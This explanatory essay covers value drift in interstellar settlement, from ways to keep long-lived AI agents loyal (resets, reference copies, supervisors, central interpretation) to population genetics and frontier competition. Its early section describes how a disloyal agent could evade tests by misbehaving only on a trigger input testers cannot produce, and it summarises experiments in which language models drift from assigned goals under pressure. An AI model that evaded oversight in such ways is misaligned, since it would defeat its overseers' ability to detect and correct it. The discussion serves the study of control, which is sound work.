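Forethought's main strategy is to limit the power of systems that have acted and learned for a long time, and give more control to systems that have changed little. The simplest method is to reset an agent to an earlier state that its makers have tested thoroughly. Resetting suits routine tasks, but an agent that needs years of local knowledge can't do its job if resets keep erasing that knowledge.

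For hard decisions, the institution could consult reference copies, which are stored versions of the original agent that it starts afresh and tells only what they need to know to judge the case. To reduce the influence of any one briefing, the institution can start many copies, present the evidence to each in a different order, and let them compare conclusions. These copies can also advise on how to brief later ones.

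Agents that must keep their experience can be supervised by copies that have changed less. In Forethought's example, researchers spend a long time on a problem, and copies of them who spend much less time on it must approve every new insight or design. The supervisors might not understand the value of each step, but they could still block a catastrophic one. They could also test the researchers in simulated crises and, if the technology allows, inspect their internal computations. A disloyal agent might evade the tests by misbehaving only when it received an input that the testers couldn't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are hard to find but easy to check. Forethought suggests putting agents under supervision whenever such an input appears. The supervisors' values could also drift if they were exposed to the same material, and a few unaffected supervisors would then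 have to raise the alarm.

Finally, a central body could interpret the goal for everyone. The other agents would then only need to be motivated to follow its rulings, which is easier to verify than whether they fully understand a complex set of values. They would also have a reason to consult it when they met something new. The central body would be a single point of failure, but it could reduce that risk by having several interpreters who settle their disagreements before issuing a ruling.

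All four methods have costs, some of which depend on whether the copies are sentient:

| Method | Cost in competence | Delay | Possible harm to sentient copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resetting | The agent loses what it has learned since the saved state | Time to relearn | Each reset erases memories and may amount to a death |
| Reference copies | The judges know little about the place they are judging | Briefing and discussion before each hard decision | Each decision starts several minds and then ends them |
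| Less-changed supervisors | Supervisors may reject good ideas that they don't understand | New work waits for approval | Constant surveillance and distressing tests |
| Central interpretation | The centre has only second-hand knowledge of local conditions | Messages at light speed, so about 50 years for a reply from Earth to Vega | Agents may have to carry out rulings that they find abhorrent |

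Forethought says that frequent resets and some of the tests would raise severe ethical problems if anyone applied them to human minds. It adds that very different minds might not suffer from such treatment, and that unscrupulous founders might use it anyway. In the example, the Vega agent has ruled that deleting a short-lived copy kills a person. If it applied that ruling to itself, it would have to object to its own resets.

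Saved states, reference copies and supervisors work at any distance because a probe can carry its own. These methods keep each colony close to the original agent, but the reference copies at Vega learn only about Vega. Those copies could endorse the local ruling with complete confidence while the copies at Altair endorsed the opposite one. A central interpreter could make the colonies agree, but only where its messages can reach them. Forethought suggests that separated colonies could instead carry a fixed procedure for settling their differences if they ever meet.

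### Groups of emulated copies

Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, had already proposed regular resets in his 2010 paper. He describes "superorganisms", groups of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. The group saves an emulation when it is rested and at its most productive, starts a copy of that state for each short task, and deletes the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might raise productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer work, the group could save a new state once an emulation had learned the necessary background.

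The same routine would keep the copies' values aligned. The group could test the saved emulation's loyalties exhaustively, and its members could agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their experiences changed what they wanted. Shulman thinks some people would accept this. He cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might accept deletion as soldiers accept the risk of death. In a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he extended the argument to intelligent programs in general.

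Two groups that distrusted each other could use resets to enforce a treaty. Each would contribute copies to a joint inspection team, whose members could independently alert the outside world to a violation. Their messages would be short and public, so nobody could hide a code in them. Regular resets to a saved state would stop the team from carrying military secrets home.

Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He doubts that the values in a large mind separate easily from its other parts. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort. He observes that species and human organisations share values much more on a small scale than on a large one, as when a firm shares them more than a nation does. He also expects a group that runs only short-lived copies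 of one mind to innovate less. Copies that specialise in different tasks may be impossible to merge again, and the single version that does best on average may be much worse at each task than the best specialist.

Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same benefits more cheaply. Before making copies, an emulation could even agree to the terms of their lives. He grants that agents with shared values coordinate better, though perhaps not much better.

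His objection about specialisation is strong for a distant colony, which may take centuries to build in conditions nobody has met before. A fresh copy would need either a saved state that included local experience or notes from its predecessors, and either could pass on the changes the reset was supposed to remove. But contracts would not help founders who want their own values to last. They allow agents with different values to cooperate, and they work only if someone can enforce them, which is hard across light years.

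### Experiments on drift in AI models

Experiments with language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text, have produced several kinds of drift, but they provide very little evidence about agents built for stability. Nobody designed these models to hold one goal for centuries, and the experiments on goals left out the saved originals and supervisors that Forethought recommends. The researchers usually supplied the goal as a line of instructions, so they tested how well a model follows an assignment rather than whether it keeps values it acquired in training.

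In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Emails and news articles then pushed the model towards a competing goal, such as profit. The drift score compares the share of available money the model invested in line with its goal against the share it invested that way in a run without pressure. Zero means no drift and 1 is the maximum. With a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was lower emissions. A more emphatic statement reduced them significantly.

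In a harder version, the models had to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its active investment decisions in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the hardest conditions, though, it failed to sell a few of the old stocks. To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless filler of the same length, which caused little drift. When they replaced only the model's own replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were copying their earlier behaviour and had not simply lost track of a distant instruction, but most of the correlations supporting this interpretation were not statistically significant.

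Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-trading test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, and gave them its record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal, though only GPT-5.1 did so in every test of this kind. The effect was milder in a hospital simulation, where only Qwen3-235B stayed notably off course after taking over from a model under pressure. The stock-trading result matters for resets because a fresh copy that takes over a colony also has to read its predecessor's record.

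Models can also pick up dispositions when they train on another model's output. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told one model to love a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on 10,000 of the sequences. In one test where the animal was the wolf, the second model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals, up from 8.9% before training. The figure was only 12.9% without the standard opening instruction that the model had seen in training. The effect disappeared when the researchers retrained the whole model instead of a small add-on to it, so they regard this as an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

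Repeated training can weaken, strengthen or reverse a disposition. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), models trained on model-written political tweets became less extreme if the original human tweets leaned strongly left or right. A moderate left-wing lean grew stronger, and a moderate right-wing lean reversed. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports that repeated training strengthened associations between gender and profession while the models kept getting better at predicting text, so a test of ability alone would have missed the change.

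In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had a model retell a 195-word news article 100 times in sequence, with a fresh run of the same model for each retelling. They repeated the whole chain 100 times. Of 26 facts in the article, an average of 8.8 survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 retellings, after which the text stabilised. In related tests, passages that began with different levels of certainty and emotion all moved towards the same moderate, analytical tone.

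The model was asked for "the important parts", so some loss was to be expected. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns of the opposite problem in other retelling experiments, where telling models to be as accurate as possible may make them look more faithful than they otherwise would. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that tighter instructions and less random word choice reduced distortion but did not eliminate it.

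According to a theory summarised in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), content drifts towards what learners already expect when each learner sees only its predecessor's output. The movement towards a common tone fits this theory. Identical copies start with identical expectations, so they could all lose the same parts of their founders' message and still agree with one another. Comparing their versions with the original message could reveal the loss, but a majority vote among the copies would not.

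## How values diverge when settlements and living things develop on their own

Identical copies of an agent tend to lose the same parts of their founders' message, but independent settlements are more likely to lose different parts because each begins with different people, raises its own children and faces its own problems.

Suppose that 30% of the people on a home world oppose the death penalty. The home world founds two settlements, and many centuries later one has abolished executions while the other regards them as a duty. The settlements could have diverged because of who the first settlers were, how their children learned from them, what conditions they faced, or how little they heard from anyone else, even if nobody in either place decided to reject the founders' values.

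### Who the founders are

If 30% of people on the home world opposed the death penalty, the share among 100 randomly chosen settlers would usually fall between 25% and 35%. Among 2,000, it would usually fall between 29% and 31%. *Cultural Evolution and Minimal Crew Size to Maintain Culture Level* (Sano, 2022) gives 2,000 as the smallest crew that would stay genetically healthy on an interstellar voyage, based on an earlier simulation. A random sample of that size would represent common opinions well but could miss rare ones. If one person in 1,000 holds a view, the chance that no settler holds it is about 14% in a group of 2,000 and about 90% in a group of 100.

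Real settlers wouldn't be a random sample, because people choose whether to go. If opponents of the death penalty were half as likely to volunteer as everyone else, they would make up about 18% of the settlers. Sending more people would not correct this.

The founders of each later settlement are another sample, drawn from the people of the settlement before. One measure of variety is the chance that two people picked at random disagree. With N founders chosen at random, each founding reduces that chance by 1/N of its value on average. After 100 foundings, groups of 2,000 would keep about 95% of the original disagreement, and groups of 100 would keep about 37%. After the 1,000 foundings of Barlow's plan, groups of 2,000 would keep about 61%, and groups of 100 would keep almost none. As each lineage became more uniform, different lineages would settle on different views.

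Biologists call this narrowing a genetic bottleneck, and Reactor's *The Fermi Paradox, Percolation, and Inbreeding* (2026) connects it with interstellar settlement. Founders can limit it by drawing each crew from several settlements. A genetics paper from the 1970s, reproduced by Mullon Lab (2024), compares new populations whose founders all come from one existing population with those whose founders are a random mix from all of them. Where the founders come from affects how much the populations differ, and even whether founding new ones increases or reduces the differences. Mixed crews would be practical near home, but a frontier settlement may have only one neighbour that can send anyone.

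### How children learn from the last generation

Values can change by chance even if every child copies someone perfectly. *Unbiased transmission* introduces a simple model in which each of N people has one of two traits, such as eating meat or not. In the standard version, each member of the next generation copies a randomly chosen member of the last. A generation here means about 25 years of human life, not the step from one settlement to the next one it founds.

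On average, the share of people with each trait stays the same, but luck moves it up or down in any one settlement until everybody has the same trait. The chance that a trait spreads to everyone equals its share at the start. If views on the death penalty spread this way, and 30% of people in each isolated settlement opposed it at the start, 30% of settlements would end up unanimously against it and 70% would have no opponents left. Any two settlements would have a 42% chance of ending on opposite sides.

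The process is slow in a large population. Removing half of the disagreement takes about 1,400 generations, or 35,000 years, among 2,000 people and about 17 million years among a million. It is much faster if a few people have most of the influence. If everyone learned from the same 20 teachers, half the disagreement would be gone in about 340 years.

Hanson calls such random shifts in who has influence "influence drift". It is one of seven influences on value change that he lists in "On Value Drift", a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Most of them would act differently in a new settlement than at home:

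| Influence | What Hanson means by it | How it could act in a new settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Values tied to entrenched systems change less | The old institutions stay behind, so less holds values in place |
| Growth | A civilisation gains more total influence over time | The views of a small group may come to shape a whole star system |
| Competition | Values that keep winning contests become more common | The nearest competitor may be light years away |
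| Influence drift | Power shifts at random between agents | One family or faction can dominate a small population by luck |
| Internal drift | An individual's values change in complex ways | Longer lives leave more time for change |
| Culture drift | People's values change together | Settlers influence one another more than they influence people at home |
| Context | Technology, wealth and a stable sun affect the other processes | Every star system has different resources and dangers |

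Hanson argues that protecting AI systems' stored values would prevent much of their internal and cultural drift, but that power could still pass between agents with different protected values.

He also expects values to change faster when society as a whole changes faster. The values of two settlements of the same age could therefore have drifted by very different amounts if only one settlement had gone through something like an industrial revolution.

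### Local conditions and the settlement of Polynesia

Settlers also change their values to suit where they live. If a settlement depends on one fragile air supply, its people may come to value obedience more than their ancestors did, and their children may regard obedience as good in itself.

The settlement of Polynesia is a human example. Related people reached islands with very different climates, and some then lost contact for centuries. Around 1500, Polynesians, probably from New Zealand, settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres to its east. The islands were too cold for the settlers' crops, so their descendants, the Moriori, lived by fishing, gathering and hunting seals. According to Moriori tradition, a leader named Nunuku-whenua forbade killing, and men settled disputes in fights that stopped when someone drew blood. In New Zealand, Māori tribes farmed, built fortified villages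 and fought wars with each other. About 900 Māori sailed to the Chathams in 1835. The Moriori met to discuss whether to resist and chose to keep Nunuku's law. The newcomers killed many of them and enslaved the rest.

Two branches of one people came to hold opposite views about killing in a little over 300 years, or about 13 human generations. It is unclear from this case which cause mattered most. The Moriori were few, isolated and short of food, and a single leader's decision may have mattered more than any of these. The case is also extreme, since many Polynesian societies that lost touch with one another kept versions of tapu, the sacred prohibitions from which English takes the word "taboo". In Hawaii, the prohibitions lasted through centuries of isolation until 1819, when the rulers deliberately ended them by openly breaking them.

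### How far apart two lineages can drift

Small changes in values add up over repeated foundings. In a simple model, a number represents a settlement's position on some question, such as how much weight it gives to the welfare of strangers. At each founding, the number changes by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance s. These variances add, so after n foundings each lineage's position has variance ns, and the expected squared distance between two lineages that separated at the start is 2ns.

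Suppose two settlements start with the same values, and each settlement's values then take an independent random step every generation, with no preferred direction. If s is the average squared size of a step, the average squared distance between the settlements' values after 100 generations is 200s. The typical distance is the square root of this, about 14 times the typical size of one step. Hanson writes that historical drift in values looks like a random walk of this kind, with no obvious limit to how far it can go, but he gives no measurements to support that description.

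Now suppose that at each founding the settlers move 10% of the way back towards a shared reference, such as a constitution or a reference copy of a founder. They keep 90% of their deviation, and therefore 0.9² = 81% of its square, before the next random step adds s. If V is a lineage's variance, then

V(next) = 0.81V + s

V stops growing when 0.19V = s, at about 5.3s. The expected squared distance between two lineages is twice that, so it levels off near 10.5s, and it comes close to this limit within 20 generations. Even a pull of 1% makes a large difference on a long chain:

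| Foundings since the lineages separated | No pull | 1% pull | 10% pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20s | 18s | 9.2s |
| 100 | 200s | 87s | 10.5s |
| 1,000 | 2,000s | 100s | 10.5s |

If better teaching halved s, it would halve the squared distance in every row, but without a pull the distance would still grow forever.

The pull works only if all the lineages return to the same reference and interpret it the same way. If each settlement instead uses its parent's latest version as the reference, the reference drifts along with the settlements, and the distance between them again grows without limit.

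The model also assumes that the steps are independent and have no preferred direction. Human settlers have similar brains, so their values might tend to drift the same way. A shared trend wouldn't increase the distance between two lineages, but it would move both away from the founders' values, so settlements could agree with one another and still have abandoned what they were founded for. If the trend at each step is a tenth the size of a typical random change, after 100 generations it becomes the main cause of their distance from the founders.

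### How much contact it takes to stay alike

Contact between settlements can also hold them together. Population geneticists use the island model, which Sewall Wright introduced in 1931, to calculate how much migration stops separate populations from drifting apart. Whitlock and McCauley (1999), in *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration*, explain its central formula:

F = 1/(1 + 4Nm)

N is the number of individuals in each population and m is the fraction of them that arrive from elsewhere in each generation, so Nm is the number of migrants. F measures how much the populations differ in how common a gene variant is, from 0 if it is equally common everywhere to 1 if every population either has only that variant or lacks it.

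The formula describes a balance. In each generation, chance closes about 1/(2N) of the remaining gap between F and 1, while migration removes about 2m of F. F stays constant when the two are equal:

(1 − F)/(2N) = 2mF

Solving this for F gives Wright's formula. Only the number of migrants matters, not the size of the population, because a larger population drifts more slowly and needs a smaller share of newcomers to offset the drift.

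With one migrant per generation, F is 0.2, which matches the calculation in *FST as a function of Nm in an island model*, a teaching page from Memorial University. F is about 0.02 with ten migrants per generation and about 0.7 with one every ten generations. If opposition to the death penalty spread like a gene variant and averaged 30%, a typical settlement would differ from that average by about 20 percentage points with one migrant per generation, and by about 7 points with ten. Conservationists have drawn a rule from the effect of migration on F, that one migrant per generation is enough to protect a small population from drift. The University of Maryland's *Evolution in Subdivided Populations* says the rule isn't as simple as it seems, because it depends on the assumptions of the island model.

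Several of those assumptions would fail in space. The model lets migrants go to any population with equal ease, whereas settlers would mostly visit their neighbours. Whitlock and McCauley note that, for the same number of migrants, populations differ much more from one another when they exchange migrants only with their neighbours. The model also assumes that drift and migration have had time to reach a balance. By their formula, populations of 2,000 that exchange one migrant per generation would take about 550 generations, or 14,000 years, to get halfway to that balance. Populations of a million would take about 7 million years. If settlements still resembled one another after a few centuries, their founders could not conclude that contact was keeping them alike.

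Whitlock and McCauley also point out that two populations can stay similar without exchanging anyone, if both receive migrants from the same source. Broadcasts from a home world might likewise keep values similar in settlements that never hear from each other.

The comparison between genes and values has further limits. The formula has a 4 because people carry two copies of most genes. For a view that each person copies from one other person, the number would be 2, and one migrant per generation would give an F of one third. More importantly, migrants' genes enter a population in proportion to the number of migrants, whereas one book can change the values of a whole settlement or go unread. The island model also leaves out selection and mutation, but people choose among ideas and invent new ones. Contact can even make groups' values diverge, if one group comes to define itself by opposing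 the other.

Whitlock and McCauley conclude that, even for genes, F can rarely be used to estimate migration accurately. For values, the model supports only the general point that a little contact can offset a lot of random drift, if people accept the values that arrive.

They also have to understand it. In *Language Development During Interstellar Travel*, McKenzie and Punske (2020) argue that a travelling community could become so isolated that people at home would no longer understand its language. Later arrivals at the same destination might also be unable to talk to the earlier ones, according to a University of Kansas account. *Interstellar space travel will have language complications for astronauts* quotes McKenzie and Punske as saying that modern English speakers find the printed text of Chaucer, who wrote about 600 years ago, extremely difficult. A multi-generation crew travelling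 20 light years at Barlow's 1% of light speed would take 2,000 years to arrive.

This is an extrapolation from languages on Earth, and according to the slides for McKenzie and Punske's 2019 talk on the subject, nobody can predict how, or how much, a language will change. Recordings, dictionaries and translation software could keep old messages readable, but settlers would then rely on a translator's choice of words for terms such as "person" or "harm". A shared constitution would have less influence if each settlement translated it differently.

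### When settlements lose the wish to expand

The wish to found more settlements can drift as well. *Computer simulation of cultural drift* (1984), by the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge, defines cultural drift as random change that is likely in areas without great practical value to a society's members. Settlers can't change their methods of recycling air very freely, because mistakes would kill them. But losing interest in a star that none of them would live to reach would not harm them. Many ultimate aims may drift in the same way, because people's daily lives depend more often on whether they can achieve their goals than on which goals they have.

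Bainbridge built a model of interstellar colonisation from a theory of social behaviour and ran it on a microcomputer. The simulated civilisations had very irregular shapes, left habitable worlds near their home planets unsettled, and expanded more slowly than models without cultural drift predict. Bainbridge presents the simulation as a demonstration that many limited civilisations could exist. This is a weaker claim than saying that drift would usually limit them.

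In *The Fermi Paradox*, Landis (1998) treats a similar idea as a problem in percolation theory, the mathematics of how a liquid flows through a porous material. Ships have a maximum range, so each settlement can reach only neighbouring stars. Messages take so long that a new settlement soon develops its own culture. With probability P, that culture is a colonising one, which settles every neighbouring star that is still free. Otherwise it never founds any settlements. A culture never switches from one kind to the other. Landis defends the mixture by comparing it with human societies, some of which explore and colonise over great distances while others have no interest in doing so (quoted in Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" XV*).

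The outcome depends on whether P is above a critical value. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (Cartin, 2014) puts this value at about 0.312 for a cubic grid where every star has six neighbours. Below it, expansion always ends inside a shell of settlements that don't want to continue. Above it, expansion can go on forever, but it leaves pockets of unsettled stars surrounded by such settlements.

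Each settlement has five neighbours besides its parent. If all five were always free, any P above one fifth would give each colonising settlement more than one colonising offspring on average. The actual threshold is higher because different lineages often try to settle the same star. Landis uses P = 1/3, which is only just above the threshold. At that value, there is about a 9% chance that none of the home world's six first settlements colonise and the expansion ends.

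Landis draws each settlement's attitude at random, regardless of its parent's. But only colonising settlements have offspring, so P is also the probability that a colonising parent passes on the wish to colonise to a new settlement. If P is 1/3, two new settlements in three lose that wish in a single generation. That is a very low rate of transmission for the descendants of people who cared enough to cross interstellar space. A civilisation that reliably taught this value would be far above the threshold. Lineages might also differ in how well they pass it on, which would select for faster expansion.

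Wiley also objects to the model's assumption that a settlement's attitude never changes after its founding. He ran a version with P = 1/3 in which expansion stopped inside a closed shell. He then gave every settlement a 1% chance per time step of switching between colonising and not colonising. Some settlements in the shell switched to colonising, and the civilisation eventually filled the simulated space. Any switching rate above zero has this effect, given enough time. Letting settlements die out can have the same effect if they last long enough, because a death in the shell opens a gap for others to pass through. Drift can therefore stop an expansion permanently only if settlements that lose interest never recover it and never disappear.

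Cartin replaces Landis's grid with the real positions of 5,481 star systems within 40 parsecs (about 130 light years) of the Sun. A star has six neighbours on average if ships can travel about 3 parsecs, so the grid is a reasonable approximation. But real stars are unevenly spaced, and ships with too short a range can't reach some groups. Cartin also lets a settlement colonise some of its neighbours and ignore others. In his simulations, settlers from elsewhere reach the Solar System only for certain combinations of ship range and willingness to colonise. A civilisation could occupy many stars and never reach the Solar System, either because its ships couldn't cross a gap or because too few settlements wanted to continue.

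### Sending life instead of settlers

Directed panspermia is the most extreme form of autonomous spread, because it involves no teaching, institutions or contact. Centauri Dreams describes a 2022 proposal by Christopher McKay, Paul Davies and Simon Worden to place microbes in comets that will leave the Solar System. A metre of ice would cut the radiation dose by a factor of about 100,000, and known organisms might survive inside for tens to hundreds of millions of years. A comet would take between 100,000 and a million years to pass near another star, where it would shed dust grains large enough to carry microbes and small enough to enter a planet's atmosphere without burning up.

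Such a comet delivers only genes. On Earth, about four billion years passed between the first microbes and the first beings who could discuss their values. If minds ever evolved on a seeded world, natural selection there would have shaped what they cared about, and they might never learn that anyone had sent their ancestors.

The novelist Olaf Stapledon imagined a way round this in *Last and First Men* (1930). His last humans scatter spores with "a definite evolutionary bias toward the essentials of human nature". Nobody knows how to create such a bias. It would also have to survive for billions of years while giving microbes no advantage, even though mutations accumulate in genes that organisms don't need.

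Buckalew (2019), in *Engineered Exogenesis*, proposes a scheme between seeding and settlement. Probes about the size of a grain of rice would carry engineered organisms that grow on arrival, prepare the planet and receive new instructions from Earth by laser. The senders would transmit human genomes last, and specialised organisms would gestate and raise the children. People on Earth could keep directing the organisms, at least at nearby stars such as Tau Ceti, where a signal takes about twelve years to arrive.

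### The case for seeding and the objection from suffering

In *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia*, Sivula (2022) bases the case for seeding life on four premises. Earth can support life for another 1 to 3.5 billion years, but life could last far longer around other stars, some of which will shine for trillions of years. Life is valuable in itself, or at least it is better for life to exist than not. Life may be rare in the galaxy, so without human help the galaxy might end up with none. Finally, humanity might destroy itself before it seeds anything. Together, these premises suggest a duty to spread life, unless stronger reasons count against it.

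To support the second premise, Sivula adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Routley. The last person alive knows that all other life will painlessly die out after her death. She could save some of it with a fair amount of effort, but she doesn't bother. Sivula thinks most people would say she acted wrongly, even though no human was left for her to harm.

Sivula also offers an argument for people who are unsure whether additional life is valuable. More life may always be better, each addition may matter less than the last, or additional life may make no difference. Seeding is good on the first two views and wastes some money on the third, so anyone who gives some weight to each has a reason to do it. The argument works only because it leaves out the possibility that additional life would be bad. If a world full of suffering is worse than an empty one, seeding could do harm.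 He takes up that possibility later and considers it a more serious threat to his case than the risk of harming alien life.

Whether such a project succeeds depends on the senders' values, which the microbes would not inherit. A planet covered in bacteria would satisfy a sender who thinks all living things have intrinsic value, but it would be worth almost nothing to a sender who values only human beings.

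*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* bases its argument on the interests of animals that might evolve or descend from the organisms sent. Most sentient wild animals on Earth die young, often from hunger, thirst, parasites, disease or injury, and nothing suggests that animals on a seeded world would fare better. Evolution favours traits that help organisms survive and reproduce, and pain is effective at making animals avoid injury and predators. Some evidence indicates that punishment guides behaviour better than reward does. Suffering would therefore probably evolve again wherever sentient animals were subject to natural selection.

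One objection is that this reasoning would also justify killing the wild animals on Earth. The paper responds that a person can think it wrong to conceive a child in order to abandon it without thinking that anyone should kill orphans. A second objection is that wild animals may experience more pleasure than suffering overall. The paper describes the evidence for this as weak and questions whether a surplus of pleasure would be enough, since some people believe that no amount of pleasure can make up for the worst agony. A third objection is that life or ecosystems have a value that outweighs the suffering. The paper argues that it is presumptuous to decide that others should live for reasons unrelated to how their lives would feel to them.

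On this account, animals on a seeded world would want to eat, mate and avoid pain because those wants had helped their ancestors reproduce. The sender's admiration for life would not shape what they wanted, although it would be the reason they existed. The objection applies only if sentient animals evolve, and nobody can estimate with confidence how likely that is. Earth had only microbes for most of its history, and a seeded planet where life stayed microbial would contain no suffering.

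The two positions also differ on the value of waiting. The paper on animal ethics points out that humanity can always seed a planet later, but could hardly undo it once life had spread. Sivula's fourth premise is that humanity may not get a later chance. He cites estimates of the risk of catastrophe, including Ord's figure of one in six over the next century. If humanity died out while it was still deciding, on Sivula's argument the galaxy might lose billions of years of life, whereas the animals that would have lived on the seeded worlds would never exist and so could not miss it.

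## Which values competition for new territory favours

Competition for unclaimed stars can push values in a particular direction, unlike random drift, because the settlements that expand fastest leave the most descendants. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) concluded that colonists at the frontier, the outer edge of settlement where ships are reaching unclaimed stars, would come to care mainly about whatever kept them there.

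### Hanson's model of the frontier

Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, and that colonies are independent enough to act on them. He also assumes that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars, so each star goes to whoever arrives first. In his scenario, the expansion has lasted so long that all slower ways of expanding have fallen behind. Technology has also stopped improving, so no colony can win with a new invention.

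A colony grows at its star for s years and then launches seeds, craft that can each start a new colony. Suppose it has resources R to spend at launch and each seed costs C. It can then launch R/C seeds. If it must launch A seeds for one to survive the journey on average, the number of new colonies it can expect is

G = R/(C·A)

Staying longer raises R, and flying farther raises A. If the seeds travel a distance x at speed v, a generation takes T = s + x/v, plus any time needed to stop. The lineage therefore advances at an average speed of x/T.

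The lineage at the leading edge is the one whose x and T make x/T as large as possible while keeping G at 1 or more. If G is below 1, the lineage dies out. If G is above 1, the lineage could spread faster by launching earlier or flying farther, though it would found fewer colonies, and a competitor that did so would pull ahead. G must therefore equal 1 at the leading edge, so on average only one seed from each colony survives to found another, however many the colony launches.

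Suppose, for example, that seeds travel at half the speed of light and half of the surviving seeds fail every 10 light years. The colony takes a while to get started, then grows quickly, then runs short of good materials:

| Years at the star | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Years per generation | Average speed (share of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 40 light years | 130 | 31% |
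| 100 | 1,024 | 100 light years | 300 | 33% |
| 200 | 16,384 | 140 light years | 480 | 29% |

Staying 100 years is the fastest of these three plans. A colony that stayed 100 years but sent its seeds only 50 light years would have 32 surviving offspring instead of one. But its lineage would average only 25% of light speed, so those offspring would eventually find the stars ahead of them occupied.

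Sturdier seeds are very valuable in such a race. If a new design halved the failure rate per light year, the 100-light-year trip would need 32 launches instead of 1,024, so the colony could spend up to 32 times as much on each seed. Hanson uses the same square-root rule to calculate that a trillion plain seeds are worth the same as a million seeds that are twice as penetrating.

Hanson finds that if the failure rate per light year is constant, colonists competing at the leading edge wait to launch until their growth has begun to slow. Before then, staying longer and flying farther is at least as fast as leaving sooner.

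### The values of colonists at the frontier and behind it

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later chapter without the mathematics, Hanson describes how the winners would live. They would put few resources into luxuries when those resources could speed up growth or travel. They would ignore what happens to a star after their seeds have left it, and accept that most seeds will fail. He thinks they could still find value and happiness in their lives, as people with hard lives do now.

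In the model, competition selects for behaviour, and only indirectly for motives. A colony might race because it values expansion for its own sake or because it wants territory for some later purpose. If both kinds of colony act alike at the frontier, competition won't favour one over the other.

In the 1998 model, colonists who fall behind through bad luck keep their ancestors' preferences and try to catch up. Because many of the stars around them are already occupied, they stay longer at each star they reach, and their seeds fall farther behind. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The frontier would leave behind abandoned colonies, unused resources that were too slow to exploit, and few inhabitants.

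His later chapter describes these regions differently. A frontier lineage could leave a few settlers behind permanently with almost no loss of speed, so selection against doing this is weak. Occupied stars take few resources to defend, so those settlers could keep their own and fill the empty ones nearby. Suppose two lineages are equally common at the frontier, but one leaves permanent settlers at one star in 100 and the other at one in 1,000. The first lineage would begin with ten times as many permanent settlements, whatever its settlers valued.

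Hanson describes such choices as somewhat arbitrary. He also points out that most of the settled volume eventually lies far behind the frontier. Even if competition at the frontier is intense, it could therefore have little effect on the values of most of a civilisation.

Slower waves of colonists with different preferences might follow and use stars that the first wave passed over. A wave from the same origin at 79% of the first wave's speed would have reached about half the volume, because 0.79³ is about 0.49. Hanson says that neglecting slower waves is perhaps the most serious gap in the paper. In the later chapter, he gives at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will fit at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years, and he offers the model as a baseline for comparing other scenarios.

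### How a small advantage grows over generations

Suppose settlements with one set of values found 5% more surviving settlements per generation than the rest, and their offspring inherit those values. After n generations, their numbers relative to the others have multiplied by 1.05ⁿ:

| Generations | Relative numbers multiply by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.16 |
| 100 | about 130 |
| 1,000 | about 10²¹ |

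If one settlement in a billion had the favoured values at the start, the share would still be about one in a billion after two generations. It would pass half after about 425 generations, and by 1,000 almost every settlement would have those values. A ratio of 10²¹ is far larger than the number of stars in the galaxy, so in practice the less successful values would have disappeared.

As a rough rule, selection becomes important once the advantage per generation multiplied by the number of generations reaches about 1. An advantage of 0.1% per generation therefore takes about 1,000 generations to become important, and even then it has multiplied relative numbers by only about 2.7.

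The calculation also depends on how reliably offspring inherit values. If a tenth of the favoured settlements' offspring lost the favoured values in each generation, and no others acquired them, relative numbers would change by a factor of 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, and the favoured values would become rarer despite their advantage. With a 5% advantage, the values spread only if the loss stays below about 4.8% per generation, so strong undirected drift can outweigh weak selection.

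Selection needs differences between agents, so exact copying limits it. But a large population produces some variants even if errors are rare. With the five-copy vote, a program changes about once in 100,000 replications, so the roughly 100 billion replications needed to explore the galaxy would produce about a million changed programs. Most changes would have no effect or would stop the probe, but a program that spread faster could start a successful lineage. With 15 copies in the vote, and if errors are independent, the chance of even one failed vote in the whole galaxy would be only about 6%.

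### How speed settles a single race

A difference in speed can decide who gets a galaxy, even without selection over many generations. Probes travelling at 0.50 of light speed take 5 million years to reach a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, while probes at 0.51 arrive about 100,000 years earlier. If the first to arrive can hold the galaxy, this 2% difference in speed decides who gets it.

A group can also afford to wait for a faster probe. Sandberg gives the condition for a late launch to win as

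L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

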